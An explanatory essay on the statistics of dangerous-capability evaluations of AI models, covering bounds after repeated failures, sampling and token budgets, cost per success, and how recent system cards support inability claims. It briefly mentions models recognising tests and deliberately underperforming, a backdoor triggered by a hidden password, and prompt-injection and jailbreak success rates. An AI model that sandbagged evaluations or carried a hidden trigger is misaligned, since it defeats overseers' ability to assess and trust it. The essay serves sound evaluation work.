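Proofs in ordinary language are much harder to check automatically. The judges on MATH-500 accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones. If those rates held for a problem with p = 0.001, an accepted answer would be correct about 0.2% of the time, hardly better than the 0.1% for an answer picked at random. Brown and colleagues suggest translating such problems into Lean so that a proof checker can check the solutions.

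For essays, Brown and colleagues note that choosing between samples may require subjective comparison rather than a pass/fail check. Readers can recognise an essay they find excellent, so the main problem is reading time rather than false positives. Reading a thousand essays at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. A reward model could shorten the list, but it might discard the essay the reader would have chosen.

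A laboratory plan may look convincing and still fail, and the reliable check is to carry it out. If an experiment costs $1,000 and one plan in a thousand works, testing plans at random costs an average of $1 million per success. A filter with T = 1 and F = 0.01 would cut this to about $11,000, but building one requires predicting which experiments will work. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and scientific discovery, includes a model in which the false-positive rate falls as a power of the effort spent checking each candidate. Reducing the rate a hundredfold takes 100 times the effort if the rate is inversely proportional to effort, and 10,000 times if it is inversely proportional to the square root of effort. The model is deliberately stylised, and the paper doesn't estimate which of these is closer to real laboratory work.

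## What repeated failure rules out

A verifier can pick out a successful attempt only if there is one, and sometimes there is none, as with the Pythia models on CodeContests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success sets a lower bound on what a system can do. How far the system's true capability exceeds that bound is unknown. Repeated failures put an upper bound only on the per-attempt success rate p under the test conditions.

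### The bound after n failures

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n independent attempts would all fail only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

After 100 failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate per attempt is 2.95%. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success, so the failures don't rule out a model that would very probably succeed within the next 100 attempts.

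| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of a success in 100 more attempts, if p is at the bound | In 1,000 more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 95% | practically 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 3% | 26% |

In the earlier example of a model that first succeeds on attempt 613, the bound after 612 failures is 0.49%. A true rate of 0.1% is well below that bound.

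The bound is the pessimistic end of a range rather than a best guess, which would need a prior distribution for p. If every value of p is equally likely before any attempts, the chance of at least one success in k more attempts after n failures is k/(n + k + 1), which is about 50% when n and k are both 100.

### How many failures to plan for

An evaluator may want to claim, with 95% confidence, that someone with k attempts has less than a 5% chance of success. At the upper bound, k attempts all fail with probability 0.05^(k/n), and this has to be at least 0.95. Taking logarithms gives:

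n ≥ k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4 × k

For k = 100, showing with 95% confidence that a model has less than a 5% chance of success in k attempts takes about 5,840 failures in a row, or about 58 times k. The multiple is so large because the claim requires both a low chance of success and high confidence. Keeping the chance below 5% requires a per-attempt success probability p below about 0.05/k, and showing that p is below some value x takes about 3/x failures. The multiple falls to 4.3 if the evaluator only wants to claim that the chance is below 50%.

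The rule applies to independent attempts at one task under fixed settings. Failures on different tasks are evidence about the average success rate, but only weak evidence about any one task. If a model attempts each of 5,840 tasks once and fails them all, its average success rate on such tasks is probably below 0.05%. Its success rate on one of them could still be 90%, since a single attempt at that task would fail 10% of the time.

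Similar prompts also provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses safety tests that build many prompts from a few templates. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

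If the verifier rejects half of all correct outputs, the bound on the true success rate doubles.

### Testing for the absence of a capability

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal test. The evaluator first chooses a safety threshold p₀, then tries to reject the hypothesis that the model's success rate is p₀ or more. To do this, the evaluator calculates the probability of seeing the observed number of successes or fewer if the rate were exactly p₀. If that probability is below 5%, the evaluator concludes that the rate is below the threshold.

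This version tolerates some successes. The table gives exact figures for a threshold of 1%.

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

The last two columns show the test's power, which is its chance of clearing a model that is below the threshold. A test that allows one or two successes needs more attempts but is less likely to fail a model because of one lucky success. A model just below the threshold will usually fail either way.

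According to their abstract, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. A hundred failed attempts, for example, can't support a claim that the success rate is below 1%, because a model with a rate of exactly 1% would fail all hundred 37% of the time. Whether a finding counts as underpowered depends partly on which threshold one reads into the policy claim. The models may still lack the capabilities, but the tests were too small to rule them out.

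A sequential test can save attempts by checking the evidence after each one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two success rates explain the results so far. With rates of 0.1% and 1%, it works like this:

1. Start with a ratio of 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success multiplies it by 0.1.
2. If the ratio reaches 19, stop and conclude that the rate is below 1%.
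3. If it falls to 1/19, stop and conclude that the test can't exclude the capability.

These limits keep both kinds of error near 5%. The test ends after 326 attempts if none succeeds, and one success adds about 250 more. If the true rate is 0.1%, the test takes around 400 attempts on average, compared with 628 for the fixed test that allows two successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% over a fixed test with similar power when the capability is absent. No test at this confidence level can clear a model in fewer than 299 attempts, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time would still have more than a 5% chance of failing them all.

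Testing several capabilities gives more chances to clear one by mistake. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each at exactly the threshold rate, ten separate tests with a 5% error rate will wrongly clear at least one about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For ten capabilities and a threshold of 1%, this raises the required run of failures for each capability from 299 to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version of the Simes correction, which is less strict because it uses all the results together.

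*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring how much a model helps people do harm, warns that corrections like Bonferroni can hide real risks. Studies of that kind usually start by assuming that the model gives no help, so a stricter test makes danger harder to detect. The warning is compatible with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's position because they start by assuming that the capability is present, in which case a stricter test makes it harder to declare the model safe. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also recommends replacing claims of "no significant difference" with equivalence tests, which require evidence that an effect lies within limits chosen in advance.

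### When a clean result is informative

Kaur calculates what finding zero harmful outputs can establish on eight existing test suites. These suites mostly use many different prompts, so the harmful-output rate is an average over prompts, not the success rate on one task. On AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, finding no harmful outputs gives an upper bound of 0.57% on that rate. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful outputs 59% of the time on AdvBench and 12% of the time on the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. For a true rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

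Kaur therefore rejects the view that such tests are close to worthless. A clean result on AdvBench multiplies the odds in favour of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by about 14, but it multiplies the odds in favour of a 0.05% rate over a 0.1% rate by only 1.3. These calculations use assumed rates and treat the prompts as independent. The suites also measure different things. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions.

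Claims about every possible input are harder to support. A model might behave safely unless its prompt contains one particular 20-character password, which testers would have practically no chance of finding at random. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove that testing a system only through its inputs and outputs can't in general certify a worst-case claim, even for simple systems such as logic circuits of limited size. They also find conditions under which finite tests can certify performance across several environments. Testing can therefore support some claims about average rates even when it can't support claims about all prompts.

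### Attempts are only half the budget

All these bounds apply to attempts under the same limit on tokens, turns, time or money. If every successful run needs 20 million tokens and the evaluator stops each run at 10 million, even a million failures give no information about longer runs. (Token limits can distort comparisons between base and trained models in the same way.)

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied this limit with Irregular, a company that sells AI evaluations. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes the results. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps by the agent. Both used software that condensed the earlier part of a long run to fit within the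 model's limited working memory.

The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, many of which had levelled off early. AISI reports that recent models could benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field's evaluations.

AISI's success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token limit doubled. If that pattern continued, repeating the gain from raising the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens would require raising it again to 250 million.

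The evidence has several limits, most of which AISI states itself. It covers only cybersecurity, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest the same gains may not appear in all software engineering tasks. The two organisations couldn't separate the model's contribution from that of the agent software around it. They made enough runs to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to measure the success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data.

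For the same number of tokens, many short runs sometimes work better than a few long ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. If those were the rates on a single task, 500 million tokens would allow either 250 short runs, with at least one success almost certain, or ten long ones, with a 97% chance of at least one. But if the task took at least 10 million tokens to solve, every short run would fail. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of task it is needs many long runs.

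AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, the 5,840 failures needed for k = 100 would cost about $58,000 for one task. They would cost about $41 at 0.7 cents each, the price Brown and colleagues paid for their cheapest software-repair attempts.

A good testing procedure can reduce the number of attempts needed. Kaur suggests measuring how often the procedure brings out the capability in a reference model known to have it. In a hypothetical example, a campaign by skilled testers succeeds 90% of the time on dangerous models and 10% of the time on acceptable ones. One failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. It would take about 4,400 failed fixed prompts to provide the same evidence, if each had a 0.1% chance of drawing a harmful output from a dangerous model and a 0.05% chance from an acceptable one. A campaign counts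 as one attempt, however many prompts it contains, because the testers choose each prompt based on earlier replies.

The comparison fails if the tested model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms while the reference model doesn't. In a template for arguing that a model is safe because it lacks a capability, AISI therefore asks for an explanation of why the evaluation was sufficient, such as evidence of precautions against deliberate underperformance. AISI also says confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the danger threshold.

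### What a success costs

The number of attempts and the length of each one can both be measured in money. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. It gives results for one model on two of the company's challenges.

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
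|---|---|---|---|---|
| exploiting the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

At a success rate of 1.7%, the cost per success is $224, which many attackers could afford. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when this cost is manageable, even if the success rate is low. Cost per success also lets evaluators compare models with different prices, since a cheap model that rarely succeeds may cost less per success than an expensive one that often does.

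The $224 figure is an average, so an attacker may have to spend more. At a success rate of 1.7%, spending that much gives about a 63% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes 175 runs, or about $670.

Estimates from rare successes are also very uncertain. Irregular doesn't state how many runs it made, but one success in 24 would give the 4.16% rate. If that was the result, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 per run, the expected cost per success could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

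The turn limit also affects the cost per success. In the network challenge, which allowed up to 1,000 turns, successful runs cost far less than the average run because the model stopped when it reached its goal, while many failed runs continued to the limit. If the evaluators had stopped every run at $10 without losing any successes, the cost per success would have been at most about $240. AISI recommends calculating the cost per success at several limits. It expects this cost to be high when the limit is too low for many runs to succeed, then to fall, and eventually to rise again as failing runs continue for longer. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult challenges.

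Irregular says the measure is most useful for assessing attackers who can try many targets, retry after failing and suffer few consequences from failure. It is much less useful when one failed attempt would alert the defenders or close off the method of attack, because the chance of success in the first few attempts then matters more than the cost. Costs also differ between attackers, who may have better tools than the evaluators or be unable to reproduce their set-up. Real systems also have defences that a test environment may lack. Irregular has a commercial interest in more thorough evaluations, but anyone can check the calculation from the success rate and the cost per run.

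When no run succeeds, the formula divides by zero. Irregular treats a complete lack of success as a likely capability threshold, which puts too much weight on the difference between zero successes and one. A model with a success rate of 1.7% has about an 18% chance of failing all of its first 100 runs, so two equally capable models can end up on opposite sides of the threshold.

The bound on p gives a better answer for unsolved tasks. After a large number n of failures, p is probably below 3/n, so the expected cost per success is probably at least n/3 times the cost of a run, or about a third of the total spent. Irregular contrasts a task still unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. If each total paid for many runs, a success on the first task probably costs at least $3,300 on average, but the lower bound for the second is only about 67 cents. These amounts fall when prices do,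 so Irregular suggests reporting the number of tokens alongside the cost.

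## Choosing the sampling budget for a claim that a model cannot do something

Repeated failures put an upper bound on p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. How low that bound has to be depends on who will use the model and what they lose when it fails. Suppose p is 0.001 and "cannot" means having less than a 5% chance of success. Then "the model can't do it" is true for someone who can make 51 attempts and so has a 4.97% chance, but one more attempt raises the chance to 5.07% and makes the claim false.

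### The full form of the claim

An inability claim is incomplete until it names the user, the number of attempts, the means of checking and the cost of a failed try. One form of words with a place for each is:

> [User] has less than a [percentage] chance of getting [result] from [model and settings] in [number] attempts of at most [length or price] each, if the attempts are checked by [means] and each failure causes [loss].

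A claim that a model cannot prove a theorem might read, "A student who runs the model 50 times at its default settings, spends at most $10 per attempt, checks each proof with Lean, and loses only the price of each failed attempt has less than a 5% chance of getting a proof of this theorem." If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the claim is true, because the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 4.9%. An evaluator who wanted 95% confidence in the claim from failures alone would need about 2,920 failures in a row.

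The consequences of a failed try matter because they determine whether the user tries again. The user's identity matters because it affects almost everything else: how much money they have, how well they can judge an output, and whether they can retrain the model.

### Free retries and a cheap automatic check

Someone who wants a formal proof can keep sampling until the proof checker accepts one or the money runs out. Write M for the money, a for the price of an attempt and c for the price of checking one output. The number of attempts is then

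k = M / (a + c)

and the right measure is pass@k at that k. For a proof checker, c is close to zero.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success on a $1,000 budget depends on the price of an attempt. At 0.7 cents, the lowest price in Brown and colleagues' software repairs, the budget covers about 143,000 attempts and success is practically certain. At $10, the average price of AISI's long cybersecurity runs, it covers 100 attempts and the chance is 9.5%. The chance falls below 5% only if an attempt costs more than about $19.

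Irregular recommends basing the cut-off on the resources of the attackers evaluators are worried about, and adding a margin because those attackers may have better agents or cheaper methods than the evaluators. This is better than picking a round number of attempts, although any estimate of an attacker's budget is partly guesswork.

### Checking that takes an expert or a laboratory

When c is large, the user can generate far more outputs than they can test. The relevant k is then the number of outputs they can test, and their chance of success depends on how well they choose which ones to test.

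Suppose three people can each run ten laboratory tests of a model's suggestions, and one suggestion in a thousand works. Each person reads suggestions until they have picked ten to test. All three pick every correct suggestion they read, but they differ in what fraction of the wrong ones they also pick.

| Share of wrong suggestions the person would pick | Outputs read, on average | Chance that at least one of ten tests works |
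|---|---|---|
| 100% (can't tell them apart) | 10 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 99 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 910 | 61% |

The precision ceiling is the chance that each tested candidate works, so ten tests give ten chances at that rate. The expert's ten tests are as likely to find a working suggestion as about 950 tests of suggestions picked at random. It is therefore fair to say that the model can't produce a working suggestion for someone who can't tell good suggestions from bad, but this is false for the expert.

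To support such a claim, an evaluator has to measure the user's judgement as well as the model's success rate, for instance by asking people with the relevant background to sort correct outputs from wrong ones. Even then, the calculation may understate what users can achieve, because they can learn from a failed test or use its results in their next prompt.

### One irreversible try

If an engineer asks a model for a command to send to a damaged spacecraft, and a wrong command would end the mission, the relevant measure is pass@1. If pass@1 is 0.1% and leaving the spacecraft alone loses nothing, sending the command makes sense only if the gain from success is more than 999 times the loss from a failure.

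This holds only if the engineer can't rehearse. With a good simulator, they could try a thousand commands on the ground, with a 63% chance of finding one that works in the simulator, and send only that one. If a command that works in the simulator has an 80% chance of working in space, the overall chance is about 51%. An evaluator should therefore use pass@1 only for the part of the job that nobody can practise or check in advance. The same is true of attacks on computer systems, because an attacker may be able to practise on a copy of the software before trying a live target.

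### Harm from any single occurrence

Some outputs do harm whenever they occur. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the harm is done without a verifier having to pick that run out of a thousand. For such outputs, k is the number of times people use the model.

At a rate of 0.001 per use, a million uses produce about 1,000 deletions. This expected number depends only on the average rate, so it is the same whether every request carries a small risk or a few carry a large one. To keep the chance of any deletion in a million uses below 5%, the rate has to be below about 1 in 19 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 58 million test runs without a deletion. Before release, a developer therefore usually has to rely on a forecast of rare behaviour, or on safeguards that limit the damage.

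OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of this kind. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. If real attacks resembled the test, the remaining 0.21% would mean about 2,100 successful attacks in every million.

### Dependable service

The measure for a shop's refund agent is pass^k when the same task recurs and pass@1 when every request is different. With a 0.001 probability of success per attempt, the chance that eight attempts at a task all succeed is 1 in 10^24.

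The easiest inability claim to support is that a model can't do a task dependably. If dependable means at least a 50% chance that eight attempts all succeed, the model must succeed on at least 92% of attempts. Such a model would fail two attempts in a row at most about 0.7% of the time, so two failures in two attempts are strong evidence that the model isn't dependable. Claiming that a model can't do the task for a user who can retry 100 times without penalty requires thousands of failures.

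The next table puts the same model, with the same success rate, in all five situations.

| Situation | Measure | Result for p = 0.001 | Is "can't" a fair description? |
|---|---|---|---|
| formal proof, 10,000 affordable attempts | pass@k | over 99.9% | no |
| laboratory suggestions, ten tests | chance that a tested candidate works | 1% to 61% | only for users with poor judgement |
| one irreversible try, no rehearsal | pass@1 | 0.1% | yes |
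| harmful output, a million uses | chance of at least one | practically 100% | no |
| dependable service, eight attempts | pass^k | 1 in 10^24 | yes |

### Objections

With a large enough sampling budget, every model would seem able to do everything. Limiting k to the number of samples a named user can afford prevents this, because typing at random would almost never produce a long proof within that limit. Random guesses can still produce short answers, so claims about those also need a comparison with guessing.

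The more serious difficulty is that an evaluator who relies on failures alone has to outspend the user by the factor of about 58 derived earlier. The evaluator can do this if the user is a criminal with $1,000, but not if the user is a government with $100 million. Evaluators can at least publish the largest user budget their evidence covers. For example, a thousand failures support the claim that the model cannot do the task for a user who makes up to 17 attempts.

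Future users may also have better ways of checking. A new filter that let the novice in the laboratory example reject 99% of wrong suggestions would raise their chance from 1% to 61%, without any change in the model. Since pass@k assumes a perfect verifier, an evaluator can report it beside the figure for today's users, as the most that better checking could achieve with the same number of outputs. Pass@k is the safer basis for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, because the developer can't take them back. A company that runs the model on its own servers can use the figure for today's users, since it can restrict the model when a better filter appears.

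Falling prices have a similar effect. Irregular gives the example of a task that costs $500 to solve today and might cost $50 in a year. Suppose a user has $500, an attempt costs $10 and p is 0.001. The user's chance of success is 4.9%, so the claim holds. If prices fall tenfold every year, the chance is 39% after one year and over 99% after two. Stating the budget in attempts and tokens keeps the claim accurate, but readers have to work out what those attempts now cost. A claim stated in dollars needs an expiry date, which can't be set precisely because future prices are uncertain.

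The last objection is that training can turn a rare success into a common one. At p = 0.001, collecting 100 correct outputs takes about 100,000 attempts, which cost $700 at 0.7 cents each. If training on those outputs raised p to 0.05, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would rise from 4.9% to 92%. In the curriculum experiments, twenty teacher solutions per round helped models solve many problems they had failed 256 times, which suggests that such jumps are possible. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed after one success in ten tries because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be made much more reliable.

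Training is less useful than this suggests for a one-off result, since someone who already has the proof has no reason to train a model to produce it again. Training also needs a verifier to identify correct outputs. It matters most for someone who wants many results of the same kind, can check them easily, and has access to the weights or a fine-tuning service. A claim about what the model can do for that user should be based on its success rate after training, though it remains hard to predict how well gains on the trained tasks will transfer to new ones.

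### Attempts and limits in recent reports

The UK's AISI tests agents on a simulated company network, where they have to complete 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos finished in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5*.

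Success rates of 3 in 10 and 6 in 10 are almost the same for an attacker who can retry freely, since ten attempts at p = 0.3 give a 97% chance of at least one success. Doubling the rate would matter much more to someone with one try, but ten runs are too few to establish that it doubled. The exact 95% intervals are 7% to 65% for the earlier result and 26% to 88% for the later one. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so a success there is weak evidence about a network that has them.

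Ten runs would be a poor basis for claiming that a model cannot do a task, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each run fails all ten 35% of the time. The Decoder also reports that performance was still improving at the largest token budgets, so a model that failed within the token limit might have succeeded with a larger one.

OpenAI's system card for Astra contains several kinds of count. In one test, the model must work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI reports success within four attempts, and noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra* gives the first-attempt figures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for ten long attack scenarios, and OpenAI's card gives the counts for the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

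| Test | Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| understanding programs without source code | one attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| understanding programs without source code | at least one success in four | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| long attack scenarios | average success rate | 59% | 27% |
| long attack scenarios | at least one success | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

On the scenarios, someone who cares about dependability would quote 59%, while someone worried about attackers who can keep trying would quote 9 of 10. On the programs, Astra solved all but two of 262 challenges (99.2%). It failed four times on each of those two, but the 95% upper bound on its success rate for either one is still 53%, so the result doesn't show that Astra can't solve them.

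Another OpenAI test scores five attempts at each task together. If any attempt reaches the final goal, the task earns full marks. Otherwise, it earns credit once for each intermediate step that at least one attempt reached, so its score can be higher than any single attempt's. This makes the measure different from pass@5, though it is reasonable for a user who can combine partial results.

The card also shows how much a negative result can depend on the set-up. Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place. OpenAI's own experts gave Astra up to 64 sub-agents to attack a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some protections after 29 hours, and into the official release after another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours. The targets and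 tools differed between the two sets of tests, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the longer runs alone. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from Irregular's tests alone that Astra can't defeat hardened software.

AISI asks evaluators to state their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, but notes that only some do. Irregular found that system cards rarely gave costs, though a few did, including those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

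### From scores to conclusions

OpenAI's safety policy sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, of which High and Critical require the strongest precautions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, so it declined to make an inability claim. By September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The definition of that threshold concerns what the model can do without human help and sets no success rate, so a few verified successes are good evidence for such a conclusion, regardless of the number of failures.

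OpenAI concluded that Astra reaches High but not Critical in biology. High covers helping novices with known threats, and Critical includes helping an expert develop a new threat. The case against Critical is that Astra scored below OpenAI's provisional threshold on each of the four current tests, which mostly measure how accurately it predicts laboratory results. OpenAI says that the thresholds for three of these tests were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts to set them.

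An expert with a laboratory needs to know whether any of the candidates they can afford to test would work, and those scores don't measure that. A model can predict poorly on average and still produce a few good suggestions that an expert would recognise. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model could do with better prompting, further training or longer runs. A low score therefore can't serve as an upper bound unless there is a separate reason to think the testers got close to the model's best performance.

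Astra refuses many biology questions, which lowers its score without showing that it lacks knowledge. As a useful precaution, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% threshold. For some of the Critical tests, OpenAI also used a version of the model trained not to refuse.

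Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 relies more on comparison and judgement. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and kept several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. On cybersecurity, Anthropic sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard Anthropic looked, and the executive summary gives no number of attempts or token limit alongside the conclusion.

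Comparing a new model with an older one is a sensible way to save on testing, but the older model's sampling budget applies to the new one only if attempts cost the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described that model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the reasoning from this comparison on condition that someone had confirmed that half the price and higher speed made no difference. They can make a difference, because if both models have a probability p = 0.001 of success per attempt, halving the price allows 100 attempts instead of 50 for the same money and raises the chance of at least one success from 4.9% to 9.5%.

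METR (2026) conducted an external test of Opus 5.5 and disclosed the test's limits. METR had access for ten business days, used five tasks, and asked whether AI was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify whether the model crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own conclusion that the model is far from replacing its researchers, which is a weaker claim than saying METR confirmed that conclusion.

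### Whether the reports support the claims

Critics argued in 2025 that AI companies' evaluation reports mostly failed to support their safety claims. They mainly objected that the companies published scores without explaining why those scores implied safety, or what results would have changed the companies' conclusions. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched or beat human experts on most of its biology tests, but OpenAI still placed it below the High threshold. The critics also thought poor testing made the models look weaker than they were. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although a real user could often make several and keep the best. When Google DeepMind recalculated its score on such a test to allow for several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

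The companies deserve some credit for publishing the material that makes this criticism possible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that such reports let outsiders review the methods. OpenAI's 2026 card also addresses part of the criticism by giving thresholds, expert baselines and, for several tests, the number of attempts. Estimating a real user's chance of success from a threshold still depends mostly on judgement. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi similarly found that several well-known negative results came from tests too small to support the accompanying claims.

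Other critics object to the thresholds. Mowshowitz complains that Claude Opus 5 had reached the top of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, leaving the company to rely on impressions. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of an earlier system card, objects that Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from significantly helping dangerous people to standing in for scarce, world-class expertise, which it calls strictly harder to cross. If that is right, a model could move from "can" to "cannot" because the result named in the claim had changed, even with p and the budget unchanged.

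Both companies make relevant concessions in their documents, though neither replies directly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case on misaligned models by claiming that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but one limitation it lists is that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. It also includes a section on the changed weapons threshold. Six days after publishing its Astra card, OpenAI revised it to add that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

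A company that can't support an inability claim can drop it and add safeguards, as OpenAI does when it takes the precaution of treating Astra as High in biology. The company then claims that users can't get harmful help past the safeguards, and that claim also needs a sampling budget. OpenAI supplies one in a test of jailbreaks that span several messages. It plots how often the model's defence succeeds for different numbers of attacks, counting a defence as successful only if the model avoids unsafe help in every attack. If each attack had a 0.001 chance of working, the defence would hold 99.9% of the time against one attack and 37% of the time against a thousand. Readers can choose the budget on the curve that fits the attacker they have in mind.
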